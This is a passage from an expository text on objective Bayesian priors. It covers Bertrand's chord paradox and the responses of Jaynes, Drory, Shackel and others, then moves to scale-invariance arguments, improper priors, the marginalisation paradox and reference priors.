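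- **Midpoint.** Every point inside the circle except the centre is the midpoint of exactly one chord. The midpoints of long chords fill a circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

All three priors treat every direction alike, so the circle's rotational symmetry gives no reason to prefer one over another. They differ in the density they give to *d*. The first has a constant density of 1. The second has density 2/(π√(1 − *d*²)), which is 0.64 at the centre and grows without limit towards the edge. The third has density 2*d*, which is zero at the centre and 2 at the edge.

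Bertrand concluded that the question was ill-posed. He thought that "choose at random" is not a well-defined instruction when there are infinitely many cases, and that the principle of indifference therefore fails in such problems.

### Jaynes's pairs of observers

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) argued that the question has one answer. He asked which prior describes the knowledge of someone told only that a long straw is tossed onto a circle. He considered several pairs of observers and required that both observers in a pair assign the same probabilities if they have the same information.

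The first pair, Mr X and Mr Y, look at the circle from different directions. The question doesn't specify a direction, so their priors must match, and the prior can depend only on the chord's distance from the centre.

The second pair look at circles of different sizes with the same centre. Let F(*d*) be the probability that a straw crossing a circle of radius 1 passes within *d* of its centre, and let the smaller circle have radius *a*. Of the straws that cross the smaller circle, a fraction F(*ad*)/F(*a*) pass within *ad* of the centre. Since the question doesn't mention size, this fraction must equal F(*d*):

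F(*ad*) = F(*a*) × F(*d*)

The solutions are F(*d*) = *d*^*q* for any positive *q*, and the probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^*q*. The distance prior has *q* = 1 and the midpoint prior has *q* = 2. The endpoint prior is not a solution, because it is not a power of *d*. If falling straws followed the endpoint prior on the large circle, about 48% of the straws that crossed a circle of half the radius would make long chords there, instead of the one-third that the prior gives.

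The third pair look at two circles of the same size whose centres are a small distance *b* apart, so one straw can cross both. If it passes the first centre at distance *r*, it passes the second at |*r* − *b* cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the line joining the centres and the line from the first centre to the midpoint of the chord. Moving the straw sideways by a millimetre changes both distances by a millimetre. The two observers can therefore give the same event the same probability only if the density over distance is equal at both distances for every displacement. That density is *q* × *d*^(*q* − 1), which is constant only if *q* = 1. The midpoint prior fails because it makes straws scarce near the centre of the circle, which cannot be true of every circle at once.

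So the answer is 1/2. Jaynes noted that the requirement about position alone determines it, and that the requirement about size then serves as a check. If the two had conflicted, the problem would have had no solution.

Henri Poincaré had already found, in 1912, the distribution of lines that stays the same when we turn or move the plane. According to Jaynes, later authors ignored it because Bertrand didn't say that the lines have this property. Jaynes argued for requiring it because, if the question has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on anything the question leaves out. He called this indifference between problems, and thought it safer than indifference between events, where intuition is unreliable. Some omissions, such as the number of oysters in Chesapeake Bay, place no restriction on the prior.

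The two observers get the same answer because Jaynes assumed at the start that the problem has one. He defended this assumption as a courtesy to whoever poses a problem, and would drop it if someone proved that the problem had no solution. He admitted that he didn't see how to apply his method to the wine and water problem, which he suspected leaves too much unspecified for any prior to satisfy every requirement.

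### What the straws can show

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, also tested his answer by standing and tossing broom straws onto a circle five inches across on the floor. They sorted the lengths of 128 chords into ten groups, and the counts matched his prediction with what he called an "embarrassingly low" value of chi-squared, a measure of the mismatch between counts and predictions. A test of this size can distinguish between Bertrand's answers. If the true probability is 1/2, the share of long chords among 128 will typically differ from it by about 0.04, while 1/3 is 0.17 away.

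But a prior describes what someone knows, and Jaynes accepted that having no reason to prefer one event over another doesn't make them happen equally often. He also accepted that a precise machine could toss straws to produce any distribution of chord lengths on a given circle. But he claimed that any rain of straws with a distribution other than the one he derived must give different results on different circles. A person who can hardly hit a five-inch circle can't control how the results vary from one circle to another.

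The experiment is therefore evidence that where a clumsily thrown straw lands doesn't depend on the exact position of a small circle. Two observers who know that a clumsy person is tossing straws have good reason to say 1/2. But there are no straws in Bertrand's question. Jaynes introduced them with the remark that "presumably, we do no violence to the problem", and his critics have mostly attacked this step.

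### Darts, spinners and falling sticks

In *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015), the physicist Alon Drory accepts the requirements about direction, size and position, and derives the other two answers from them. He begins with a straw that can turn around a dart. We throw the dart at the circle and turn the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of a chord. If we then move the circle slightly, the midpoint stays where it is and the straw has to turn, whereas with Jaynes's straws the line stayed where it was and the midpoint moved. The requirement that position should make no difference now means that equal areas of floor must have equal probability. That makes *q* equal to 2 and the probability of a long chord 1/4.

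In another procedure, a person stands at the centre of the circle, spins a needle, and walks the way it points until they reach the circumference. There they spin the needle again and draw a line along it in both directions. The procedure involves only angles, so the size of the circle makes no difference. The circle's position makes no difference either, because the circle is already in place when the procedure starts. But the question doesn't say which way the person faces before each spin, so the prior must be flat over both angles, which gives a probability of 1/3.

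Jaynes had ruled out this answer by comparing a circle with a smaller one inside it, assuming that the same straw makes a chord in both. With the needle, the smaller circle would need its own two spins, so his comparison doesn't apply.

One might object that darts and needles choose points, from which a person then has to construct the chord, so Drory tried a method that produces a chord directly. He balanced a thin pointed stick upright on the circumference of a circle and let it fall. In 700 attempts, it fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords were long, a proportion of 0.339, which is close to 1/3 and far from 1/2.

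Both experiments matched their predictions because each prediction was based on an analysis of the procedure used. Drory concludes that symmetry arguments cannot select a procedure, but he thinks they help once we know it, especially when it isn't obvious which quantity should get a flat prior. For example, tossing a straw doesn't select a midpoint, so someone who describes chords by their midpoints can't simply spread credence evenly over the midpoints.

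Even so, Jaynes's procedure has an advantage, since it is the only one of the four that a person could carry out blindfolded. The others require us to see the circle to find its centre, place a stick on its edge or turn a straw around a dart. If "at random" means that the line is placed without regard to the circle, 1/2 is the right answer. But this is an interpretation of the question, and someone who thinks of a chord as two points on a circle joined by a line can't choose one without referring to the circle.

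### One question or several?

In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), the philosopher Nicholas Shackel wrote that there are only two strategies for solving the paradox. The Distinction strategy is to concede that Bertrand's wording is unclear and separate it into several clear questions, each with one answer. The Well-posing strategy is to maintain that Bertrand asked one clear question, which can be answered with the principle of indifference. Jaynes followed the Well-posing strategy.

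His main example of the first is Louis Marinoff, who argued in 1994 that Bertrand had failed to specify how the chord is generated. Marinoff distinguished chords generated by a procedure on the circumference, outside the circle and inside it. By the end of his paper he had separated the problem into seven questions and allowed that there might be infinitely many. He saw no paradox, because the principle of indifference answers each one consistently.

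Shackel replies that Bertrand asked about random choice in general. Someone who asks how to get to the river bank is asking one question, even if there are several routes. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because any route leads there, whereas the methods of choosing a chord give different probabilities and Bertrand wanted a single one.

Shackel's other argument is better. The principle of indifference is supposed to tell us what to believe when we lack information, and that should include information about how the chord was chosen. Van Fraassen made a similar complaint about incompletely described problems, as we saw with the wine. Marinoff's distinctions keep the principle consistent, but they give no answer to someone who has heard only Bertrand's question.

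Shackel's objection to the Well-posing strategy is that Jaynes solved a narrower problem than Bertrand's. Bertrand asked about any circle, and he didn't say that a chord chosen in one circle, when extended, is also the chord chosen in every other circle it crosses. Tossed straws add that link between circles. Drory later found the same gap by a different route, using his darts.

He also explains why there is no obvious way to spread credence evenly over the chords. Because there are infinitely many, we need a measure of how large each collection of them is. The area of the floor doesn't provide one, since a chord is a set of points rather than a single point. We first have to match the chords with something we can measure collections of, such as distances, angles or midpoints, and there are infinitely many ways to do so.

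Shackel thinks we can at least rule out the uniform prior over midpoints. All the diameters share one midpoint, which has no area, so this prior gives infinitely many chords a combined probability of zero, and he finds that objectionable. But the other two priors also give the diameters a probability of zero, since a diameter lies at a distance of exactly 0 from the centre and leaves the circumference at exactly 90 degrees. Drory avoids the difficulty by asking about chords that are not diameters. He points out that Bertrand first asked for the probability of a *shorter* chord, which no diameter can be.

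The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano argued, in manuscripts he never published, that the midpoint answer of 1/4 is correct because each point inside the circle except the centre is the midpoint of exactly one chord. He tried to correct the other answers by multiplying the odds against a long chord by three, because the midpoints of the shorter chords travel on average three times as far as those of the longer ones when the circle rotates. Under the distance prior, this changes the odds of a long chord from 1:1 to 1:3, a probability of 1/4. Shackel (2024) shows in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* that the same correction changes the odds under the endpoint prior from 1:2 to 1:6, a probability of 1/7.

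In the same article, Shackel says that the principle of indifference is a necessary truth. He thinks it makes no sense for two events to have different probabilities if we have no epistemic reason to discriminate between them. Yet the chord seems to prove the principle false, because applying the principle to it implies that 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 are equal. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Shackel and Rowbottom found that the maximum entropy rule handles the chord no better and leads to a new paradox.

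Shackel's 2007 article concluded that the paradox still refutes the general principle. His 2024 book of the same title, *Bertrand's paradox and the principle of indifference*, offers a solution in which a more general principle about evidence and belief limits the cases to which the principle of indifference applies. He describes this as in the spirit of Bertrand, who also thought that indifference did not apply to such cases. Two observers who accepted a limit that excluded the chord could agree that their ignorance gives them no prior for it, much as Keynes would have said about life around Sirius, but neither could then say how probable a long chord is.

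### Averaging over every way of throwing

If not knowing the method is just more ignorance, the observers could try spreading their credence evenly over the methods too. Shackel considered this in 2007 and called it meta-indifference. Each method corresponds to a prior over chords, and the observers would average these priors. He rejected the idea because the set of all priors has no natural measure of size either. Different ways of spreading credence over it give different averages, so Bertrand's paradox returns one level up. Trying to be indifferent between those ways raises the same problem at the next level, and so on without end.

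Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi had meanwhile calculated such an average in *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox* (2014), which separates an "easy" problem from a "hard" one. The easy problem is to say what somebody throws: a stick, two pebbles that land on the circumference, or one pebble that lands inside the circle and marks the chord's midpoint. The hard problem is to say what "at random" means for that object. A person could throw a stick in a way that favours any position, so a long chord can have any probability from 0 to 1, depending on the way of throwing. The question doesn't specify a way of throwing, so they average over all of them.

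To do this for the stick, they let its position run from 0 to 2, from one side of the circle to the other, and cut this range into *n* equal cells. They then pick some of the cells and suppose that the stick is equally likely to land anywhere in those and never lands in the others. There are 2^*n* − 1 ways to pick at least one cell, so four cells give 15 ways of throwing the stick. With four cells, the chord is long if the stick lands in either of the two middle ones. The probability of a long chord ranges from 0 to 1 across the 15 ways and averages exactly 1/2.

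Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi show that the average over ways of throwing equals the answer from a flat prior for every number of cells *n*, and that increasingly fine cells can approximate any way of throwing. The same procedure gives 1/3 for two pebbles and 1/4 for one pebble inside the circle. The three answers therefore apply to three different objects, and averaging doesn't determine which one to use.

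Shackel devotes a chapter of his book to this average. According to Sassoli de Bianchi's *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026), Shackel objects that the equal cells, the all-or-nothing choice of cells and the equal weights are all arbitrary. He also repeats the charge of a regress, and argues that labelling the chords differently gives a different average. Sassoli de Bianchi admits that the original argument about imitating every way of throwing was faulty and repairs it. He answers the other objections with two theorems.

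The first concerns a prior over priors, which is a distribution of credence over the possible ways of throwing. Suppose we cut the range of positions into equal cells and shuffle them, moving each cell's probability with it. If no such shuffle changes the prior over priors, the average way of throwing must be uniform over positions.

1. Because we can swap any two cells without changing anything, each cell has the same average probability.
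2. These averages add up to 1, so with *n* cells each is 1/*n*.
3. This holds however finely we cut the range, and only a flat density has this property.

The proof holds for any number of ways of throwing, whatever their shapes and however much weight each one gets. Shackel is right that there are many priors over priors and that no single one is *the* even spread. But all those that pass the shuffling test have the same average, so nobody needs a third level of priors to choose between them.

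In the second theorem, we can stretch or compress the pieces before putting them back. The theorem shows that no probability measure stays the same under all these rearrangements. If one did, it would have to stay the same under plain shuffles, so it would have to be flat and give probability 1/2 to the positions from 0 to 1. We can then compress that half into the positions from 0 to 1/2 and stretch the other half to fill the rest. The positions from 0 to 1/2 now hold probability 1/2, but a flat measure gives them only 1/4.

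So we can't be indifferent over chords until we have a measure of size, and indifference can't supply one, however many levels we add. Sassoli de Bianchi concedes that this is the mathematical core of Shackel's point about labels. In his companion paper, *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026), he adds that the paradox will keep arising "whenever the easy problem is left implicit". Similarly, in the wine example, the only set of priors that stayed the same under every rearrangement was the set of all priors.

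### Where the measure of size comes from

On Sassoli de Bianchi's view, the thrown object determines the measure. A stick that lands on the floor marks a line, and apart from a constant factor, only one measure on lines stays the same when we move or turn the floor. This is the measure Poincaré found, and it is why the average for the stick agrees with Jaynes's result. For two pebbles, the measure comes from rotating each around the circle independently.

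This reply stops the regress for an observer who knows what the object is, but an observer who has heard only Bertrand's question doesn't know that. Shackel suggested giving the three objects equal weight, which makes the probability of a long chord (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/3 = 13/36, or about 0.361. Sassoli de Bianchi answers that this describes a different procedure, which begins with choosing an object at random.

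But an ignorant observer might also do this, and her result depends on which methods she lists. If she adds Drory's falling stick as a fourth method, the average becomes 17/48, or about 0.354. The observers of Sirius had the same problem, since their credence in life changed with the number of alternatives they listed.

Even observers who agree about the object and pass the shuffling test may part company once they see a chord. Sassoli de Bianchi mentions a family of priors over priors that pass it, called Dirichlet processes. If everybody throws the stick in the same unknown way, and *h* of the first *n* chords are long, such a prior gives the next one a probability of

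(λ/2 + *h*) / (λ + *n*)

of being long. Here λ measures how stubborn the observer is, as it did in Bradley's treatment of the coin. Before any throw, every observer says 1/2. After a single long chord, an observer with λ = 1 says 0.75 and one with λ = 100 says 0.505. The theorem guarantees that they share an average, but it doesn't tell them how strongly to hold to it.

They could avoid this disagreement only by being certain of the flat prior from the start. If they consider only ways of throwing in which no exact position has a positive probability, an observer who passes the shuffling test must be certain that the throws are evenly spread, although she has never seen one.

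### What the two observers must share

Suppose two people answer Bertrand's question without conferring. One pictures a line crossing the circle, and the other pictures two points on the circumference joined by a line. If each spreads her credence evenly over the possibilities she pictures, the first answers 1/2 and the second answers 1/3. Both know the same geometry, and each can translate her description of any chord into the other's.

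The two people would agree if they knew more. Shackel mentions birds flying over a round flower bed, where the points at which each bird enters and exits are the ends of a chord. If they know that the birds fly straight and ignore the bed, both have a reason to use the measure on lines, and both should say 1/2. If they learn instead that a computer program picks two random angles on the circumference, both should say 1/3. Either way, each person can work out the measure from what they know about how the chord arises, without any further agreement.

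Without such facts, observers have to share an idea of what a chord is, and of what counts as the same problem when the circle moves. Jaynes's rule that unmentioned things make no difference isn't enough, because his observers and Drory's can both follow it and still reach answers that differ by a factor of two. They would also have to agree that the line comes first and the circle afterwards. Two physicists might agree about this, since Drory reports that Jaynes's solution has long appealed to physicists, but they would agree because they had learned the same solution.

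## Two observers whose clocks run at different rates

Jaynes had to add a falling straw to Bertrand's question before his pairs of observers could agree. Five years earlier, he had used the same kind of argument on a problem that needs nothing added.

In Jaynes's example, Mr X and Mr X′ watch the same random process. We can picture a counter clicking beside a weakly radioactive rock. The clicks come independently of one another at a steady average rate λ, which neither man knows. Their clocks run at different speeds, and neither man knows how his own compares with any standard. The probability of exactly *n* clicks in a time *t* is

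P(*n* | λ, *t*) = e^(−λ*t*) (λ*t*)^*n* / *n*!

The rate and the time enter this formula only through their product, λ*t*. The argument then takes five steps.

1. While Mr X's clock advances by *t*, Mr X′'s clock advances by *t*′, and *t* = *qt*′ for some factor *q*. Both men are describing the same clicks, so λ*t* = λ′*t*′, and therefore λ′ = *q*λ.
2. Let f be Mr X's prior density over λ and g be Mr X′'s prior density over λ′. A narrow range of rates on one clock corresponds to a range on the other. To be consistent, the men must give the two ranges the same probability: f(λ) dλ = g(λ′) dλ′.
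3. Since dλ′ = *q* dλ, this means f(λ) = *q* g(*q*λ).
4. Both men know only that they are timing a process with an unknown rate. By Jaynes's demand that the same information should lead to the same prior, g and f are the same function, so f(λ) = *q* f(*q*λ).
5. The clocks could differ by any factor, so this must hold for every positive *q*. Setting λ = 1 gives f(*q*) = f(1)/*q*. The prior is therefore proportional to 1/λ.

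This prior gives a rate between 1 and 10 the same weight as a rate between 10 and 100, on either clock. If each man instead used the density e^(−λ) on his own clock, each would expect about one click per unit of time. Their expectations would differ by a factor of 60 if Mr X's clock counted seconds and Mr X′'s counted minutes, even though both men have the same knowledge.

Kass and Wasserman give the parallel argument for an unknown position. One statistician records a measurement with a normal (bell-curve) error around an unknown position θ. Another records the same measurement plus a constant *a*, as if the two had numbered the mileposts on a road from different towns. If f and g are their prior densities, consistency requires f(θ) = g(θ + *a*), and equal knowledge requires g = f. So f(θ) = f(θ + *a*) for every *a*, which is true only if f is flat.

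### What the observers must know

This version of the agreement argument is stronger than the earlier ones because it does not assume that the two observers find the same quantity natural, or even that they use the same units. It starts from a difference between them and shows that only one kind of prior lets them agree despite it.

In exchange, it adds the premise that the observers know nothing about the unknown except that it is a rate, or that it is a position.

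Knowing that a quantity is positive isn't enough to make it a rate. Jaynes considers a positive quantity θ related to an unknown position μ by μ = θ − 1/θ. As θ runs from zero to infinity, μ runs over the whole real line. A flat prior on μ becomes a density on θ proportional to 1 + 1/θ², not 1/θ. The observers must know how the probabilities of the data depend on the unknown, which they do here because they accept the formula for the clicks.

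The premise also requires that the observers know nothing more, which is never quite true. Jaynes admitted that moving the origin from St. Louis to the Andromeda nebula, or changing the scale from an atom to a galaxy, would alter any earthly problem. Someone who can hear separate clicks knows that they do not come a billion times a second. Jaynes thought the argument still held within the range over which the observers are ignorant, and he saw its result as a starting point for building a realistic prior. But two observers who each limit the range using their own knowledge may choose different limits.

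### Priors with an infinite total

No proper prior can pass the clock test. Suppose one did, and let *m* be its median, so that Mr X thinks the true rate is equally likely to be above or below *m*. Mr X′ has the same prior, so his median is also *m*, but measured by his own clock. Because the clocks run at different rates, the two medians are different physical rates, and the two men disagree. The same reasoning applies to the statisticians with different mileposts. Complete ignorance of scale or position therefore requires an improper prior.

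Although the prior 1/λ has an infinite total, the posterior is proper after a single click. After *n* clicks in time *t*, the posterior is proportional to λ^(*n* − 1) e^(−λ*t*), which has mean *n*/*t* if *n* is at least 1. If there are no clicks, the posterior is proportional to e^(−λ*t*)/λ, which still has an infinite total because of the weight it puts near zero.

Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2018), in *Statistics with improper posteriors*, argue that one can work with this result as it stands, using Alfréd Rényi's theory in which the basic objects are conditional probabilities. For example, before listening, the observers find a rate between 1 and 2 clicks per minute and a rate between 2 and 4 equally credible. After a silent minute, they favour the lower range by about 3.8 to 1. They have clearly learned from the data, even though they still cannot say how probable either range is.

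To get an ordinary probability, they would have to choose a smallest possible rate. After a silent minute, the probability that the rock clicks more than once an hour is 0.53 if the smallest rate is one click a day and 0.21 if it is one click a century. Kass and Wasserman warn more generally that replacing an improper prior with a very spread-out proper one does not remove the difficulty, because the answer then depends on how far the proper prior spreads.

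The infinite total also weakens the clock argument. Multiplying an improper prior by a constant changes no posterior, so the two men need only proportional priors to agree in practice. If both use a flat prior on the rate, converting it from one clock to the other only divides it by *q*, so they reach equivalent posteriors, with mean (*n* + 1)/*t*. Any other power of λ also works, provided the posterior is proper. Kass and Wasserman call this weaker requirement relative invariance and note that it allows many more priors. After one click, two men with flat priors both estimate the rate at about 2/*t*, while two men with the prior 1/λ both estimate it at about 1/*t*.

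One way to restore uniqueness is to let the observers differ in how they describe the clicks as well as in their clocks. If one counts clicks per second and the other counts seconds per click, a prior proportional to λ^(−*k*) on the rate becomes τ^(*k* − 2) on the average wait τ = 1/λ. The two priors have the same form only when *k* = 1. Jeffreys defended 1/σ for a standard deviation in the same way. This argument is less compelling than the one about clocks, because a rate and a wait appear differently in the formula for the clicks.

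The statistician Mervyn Stone suggested a better test. An improper prior should stand in for proper priors that somebody could really hold, so its posterior should be close to theirs for data that are likely under those priors. *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law* (Wallstrom, 2007) illustrates the test with an example of Stone's, in which a measurement *x* of an unknown position θ has a standard deviation of 1 and the prior is proportional to e^(*c*θ). Moving the origin only multiplies this prior by a constant, so two observers who use different mileposts will agree, but both will centre their posteriors on *x* + *c*.

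We can approximate this prior near the origin with a normal distribution of mean *cn* and variance *n*, letting *n* grow. Someone who held that proper prior would expect a measurement *x* near *cn*, far from the region where the approximation is good, and their posterior for such a measurement would be centred close to *x*. The improper prior therefore fails Stone's test, whereas a flat prior passes. For the clicks, the result depends on the experiment. If the two men count clicks for a fixed time, a flat prior on the rate passes too. Someone who spreads credence evenly over rates from 0 to some very large limit expects a large count, and the limit hardly affects the posterior for nearly all the counts they expect. If the men instead time the wait for a set number of clicks, 1/λ passes and the other powers of λ fail. Stone's test therefore gives them a reason to choose Jaynes's prior only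 in the second experiment, and only if both accept the test.

### An unknown mean and an unknown spread

Many measurements have two unknowns, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Suppose two observers have rulers with different units and different zeros, so that one reads *x* where the other reads *ax* + *b*. Then μ′ = *a*μ + *b* and σ′ = *a*σ. A small region of possible values grows by a factor of *a* in each direction, so the argument about the clocks now gives

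f(μ, σ) = *a*² f(*a*μ + *b*, *a*σ)

Changing only *b* shows that f cannot depend on μ, and changing *a* then shows that it is proportional to 1/σ².

Jaynes reached a different answer because he used a different transformation, μ′ = μ + *b* and σ′ = *a*σ, which stretches the spread but not the scale on which the mean is measured. The region grows by only one factor of *a*, so the condition becomes f(μ, σ) = *a* f(μ + *b*, *a*σ) and the prior is 1/σ. A change of ruler cannot produce this transformation, because stretching the measurements about their mean requires knowing the mean.

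A better argument for 1/σ, which Kass and Wasserman credit to Villegas, is based on the choice of a reference point. One observer might describe a bell curve by its centre and standard deviation. Another might use the point one standard deviation above the centre and twice the standard deviation. In general, μ′ = μ + *b*σ and σ′ = *a*σ. If all such observers should have the same prior f, then f(μ, σ) = *a* f(μ + *b*σ, *a*σ), and the solution is again 1/σ.

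Both priors therefore come from invariance arguments, and the mathematics alone does not favour either. Mathematicians call 1/σ² the left Haar measure and 1/σ the right Haar measure, after the two orders in which a change of scale and a shift can be combined. When only a rate or only a position is unknown, the order makes no difference and the two measures are the same.

The choice of prior matters when there are few data. Suppose the only measurements are 1 and 3. The probability that μ is positive is 0.85 with the prior 1/σ and 0.95 with 1/σ². Observers with different rulers can still use either prior, because changing rulers only multiplies it by a constant.

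### Why Jeffreys rejected his own rule

Jeffreys's general rule also covers several unknowns. The Fisher information is then a matrix with a row and a column for each. Each entry is the average product of the log-likelihood's slopes with respect to the row's unknown and the column's unknown, and the prior is proportional to the square root of the matrix's determinant. For a normal measurement, the entry for μ is 1/σ², the entry for σ is 2/σ², and the other entries are zero. The determinant is 2/σ⁴, so the prior is proportional to 1/σ².

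Jeffreys found this unacceptable, according to Kass and Wasserman, because it doesn't account for the number of unknown means. Suppose 30 measurements share one unknown standard deviation, σ. If they come from a single group, we estimate one mean. If they come from ten groups, we estimate ten, which should leave less information about the spread and so more uncertainty about each mean. Degrees of freedom measure this information, and are roughly the number of independent pieces of evidence about the spread. The prior 1/σ gives 29 degrees of freedom with one mean and 20 with ten, while the general rule gives 30 in both cases.

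This fault becomes an error that no amount of data can correct in a problem that Neyman and Scott posed in 1948. Suppose we weigh each of many people twice on the same scale to learn how much its readings vary. Each person adds two readings but also one unknown weight. As we weigh more people, the estimate of the variance under the general rule approaches half the true value, while the estimate under the prior 1/σ approaches the true value.

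Jeffreys solved this by judging the mean μ and the spread σ independent beforehand and applying his rule to each separately. If σ is known, the rule gives a flat prior on μ, and if μ is known, it gives 1/σ, so the product is 1/σ. He had a good reason for the change, but it concerns how the results behave, not what the observers know before they measure.

Later arguments for 1/σ also rest on the results it gives. It is the prior that passes Stone's test, and its posterior probabilities match long-run frequencies. For example, two independent readings from a bell curve fall on opposite sides of its centre, μ, half the time. For readings of 1 and 3, the prior 1/σ gives a probability of exactly 1/2 that μ lies between them, while 1/σ² gives 0.71.

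Even 1/σ depends on how the observers record their data. Kass and Wasserman give an example by McCullagh with the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, where σ measures the width. If a quantity has a Cauchy distribution, so does its reciprocal. One observer could therefore record an electrical resistance and another the corresponding conductance, and both would have a problem of the same form. But if the second applies the prior 1/σ to the conductances and converts it to resistances, the result is 1/(σ(μ² + σ²)). The rejected prior 1/σ² converts into itself. The observers can therefore choose a prior that stays the same under this change or one that behaves well with many means, but neither of these two priors does both.

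### One ratio and two posteriors

The best-known objection to improper priors is the marginalisation paradox, which Dawid, Stone and Zidek published in full in 1973. Its simplest example again involves an uncalibrated stopwatch, which we use to time the wait *x* for a click from one rock and the wait *y* for a click from another. The second rock clicks at an unknown rate φ and the first at θφ, so θ is the ratio of the second rock's average wait to the first's. We want to know θ, for which we have a proper prior π(θ).

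The ratio *z* = *y*/*x* does not depend on the stopwatch, and its probability density, θ/(θ + *z*)², does not depend on φ. Now consider two Bayesians, B1 and B2.

- B1 uses both waits and puts a flat prior on φ. The likelihood is θφ² e^(−φ(θ*x* + *y*)). Averaging over φ gives a posterior proportional to π(θ) θ/(θ + *z*)³.
- B2 learns only the ratio *z*. The posterior is proportional to π(θ) θ/(θ + *z*)².

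B2, who knows only the ratio *z* of the two waits, reaches a different answer from B1. Yet B1's posterior depends on the data only through *z*, so knowing the actual waits seems to add nothing. For example, suppose θ is either 1 or 10, with equal prior probabilities, and the two waits are equal, so *z* = 1. B1 gives θ = 1 a probability of 0.94, and B2 gives it 0.75.

With proper priors this cannot happen, because B2's probability would be an average of B1's probabilities for the possible values of *x*, given *z*. If B1's probability is the same for every *x*, the average must equal it. With a flat prior on φ, the possible values of *x* have infinite total weight, so there is no such average.

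Jaynes rejected the charge of inconsistency. According to Wallstrom, he held that the two Bayesians had used different prior information and should therefore be expected to differ. This is partly right, because a flat prior on φ gives ten times as much weight to rates between 10 and 100 as to rates between 1 and 10, and B2 has no such opinion. But if B1's opinion about φ were ordinary information, *x* would be relevant too, because it would help show whether that opinion was right.

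Stone, Dawid and Zidek, in *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, make this precise by giving φ a proper prior proportional to e^(−εφ), which becomes flatter as ε shrinks. B1's posterior is then proportional to

π(θ) θ / (ε + *x*(θ + *z*))³

and *x* does matter. If we hold the data fixed and let ε approach zero, we get B1's original answer. But someone who held this prior would expect φ to be about 1/ε, and so would expect *x* to be about as small as ε. For the waits such a person expects, the ε in the formula never becomes negligible. B1's flat prior therefore fails Stone's test.

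Stone and colleagues now prefer the word "inconsistency", because closer inspection can resolve a paradox. They also offered to bet against anyone who sided with B1, using a computer to draw θ from the agreed prior and then *z* from its distribution. In the example above, B1 should accept odds of up to about 16 to 1 in favour of θ = 1. But θ = 1 would be true in only about three of every four simulated cases where *z* is close to 1, so B1 would lose a lot of money.

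Others question B2's side of the comparison. Taraldsen and colleagues say that, in Rényi's theory, B2's formula applies to someone who knows φ as well as *z*, so it does not conflict with B1's. Stone and colleagues had answered a similar criticism by saying that B2 starts from the value of *z* alone and need not derive anything from B1's model. Their answer seems right, because B2 needs only a proper prior and a proper distribution for the data, and has both.

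The conflict disappears if B1 replaces the flat prior on φ with 1/φ. Averaging over φ then gives θ/(θ + *z*)², the same as B2. Mr X and Mr X′ derived the prior 1/φ from their clocks, so the example supports Jaynes's prior, though it counts against improper priors in general.

Wallstrom had earlier taken Jaynes's side and argued in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors* (2003) that there was no reason to expect agreement. In 2007 he instead showed that the paradox cannot arise if every improper prior must pass Stone's test. The usual priors for an unknown position or scale pass, but the priors that should represent ignorance in problems with many related unknowns apparently cannot. He concluded that the paradox remains "a serious challenge to objective Bayes". Two observers can therefore rely on the clock argument for simple problems, but they can't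 assume it extends to complicated ones.

### When the prior depends on the question

A prior that works well for each unknown separately can work very badly for some combination of them, as the thousand coins showed. In an example from Kass and Wasserman, we measure 100 unknown quantities once each, with normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and put a flat prior on each quantity. To estimate the sum of their squares, the flat prior leads us to add 100 to the sum of the squared measurements, whereas the usual unbiased estimate subtracts 100. If all the quantities are zero, the first method gives about 200 and the second about 0.

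One response is to choose the prior to suit the question. José Bernardo proposed this in 1979, and he and James Berger later developed it. A reference prior is the one with which we expect to learn the most from the data. The expected gain is the average of log(posterior/prior), which measures how far the posterior is likely to move from the prior. The reference prior maximises this gain as the number of repetitions of the experiment grows without limit. For a well-behaved model with a single unknown, it agrees with Jeffreys's general rule.

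When there are several unknowns, one must first say which is of interest. The method then goes as follows.

1. Hold the quantity of interest fixed and find the reference prior for the other unknown.
2. Use that prior to average the other unknown out of the model.
3. Find the reference prior for the quantity of interest in the model that remains.
4. Multiply the two priors.

For normal measurements with μ as the quantity of interest, this gives 1/σ. Now suppose we care about δ = μ/σ, the mean as a multiple of the spread. In terms of δ and σ, the Fisher information has the entry 1 for δ, (2 + δ²)/σ² for σ, and δ/σ for the two combined. With δ fixed, the prior for σ is again proportional to 1/σ. Not knowing σ reduces the information about δ from 1 to

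1 − (δ/σ)² / ((2 + δ²)/σ²) = 2/(2 + δ²)

The square root of this is the prior for δ. Multiplying the two and converting back to μ and σ gives a joint prior proportional to

1 / (σ√(σ² + μ²/2))

which is not the same as 1/σ.

Suppose two agronomists test a fertiliser on two plots and see gains of 1 and 3. One wants to know the average gain, μ, and the other wants to know μ/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the gain from plot to plot. Each uses the reference prior for her own question. Both can also calculate the probability that the fertiliser helps on average, since μ is positive exactly when μ/σ is positive. The first gets 0.85 and the second gets 0.92.

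So observers with equal knowledge but different questions can disagree, even about a proposition they understand in the same way. The agronomist who wants to know both things gets two probabilities for one event from the method. With more unknowns, she must rank them by importance, and different rankings generally lead to different priors. The prior can also depend on how she imagines repeating the experiment. For a series in which each value depends partly on the one before, she gets one prior by imagining many series of the same length and another by imagining a single series that never ends.

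Defenders of reference priors can reply that these priors don't describe anyone's beliefs. Kass and Wasserman compare them to a default option in a computer package. When Irony and Singpurwalla asked Bernardo whether people who use such priors are "really not honest Bayesians", he said he would not call them dishonest, but that too often they don't fully understand what the priors imply. If reference priors are defaults, 0.85 and 0.92 are two standard summaries of the evidence, and nobody has to hold both as credences.

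This reply avoids the contradiction by giving up Jaynes's aim in the clock argument, which was to find one prior for each state of knowledge. Wallstrom distinguishes that kind of objective Bayesianism from a newer kind, in which the prior may also depend on the quantity being estimated. The agronomists can still agree without conferring if both adopt the newer method and happen to be estimating the same quantity.

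## A die whose average is known

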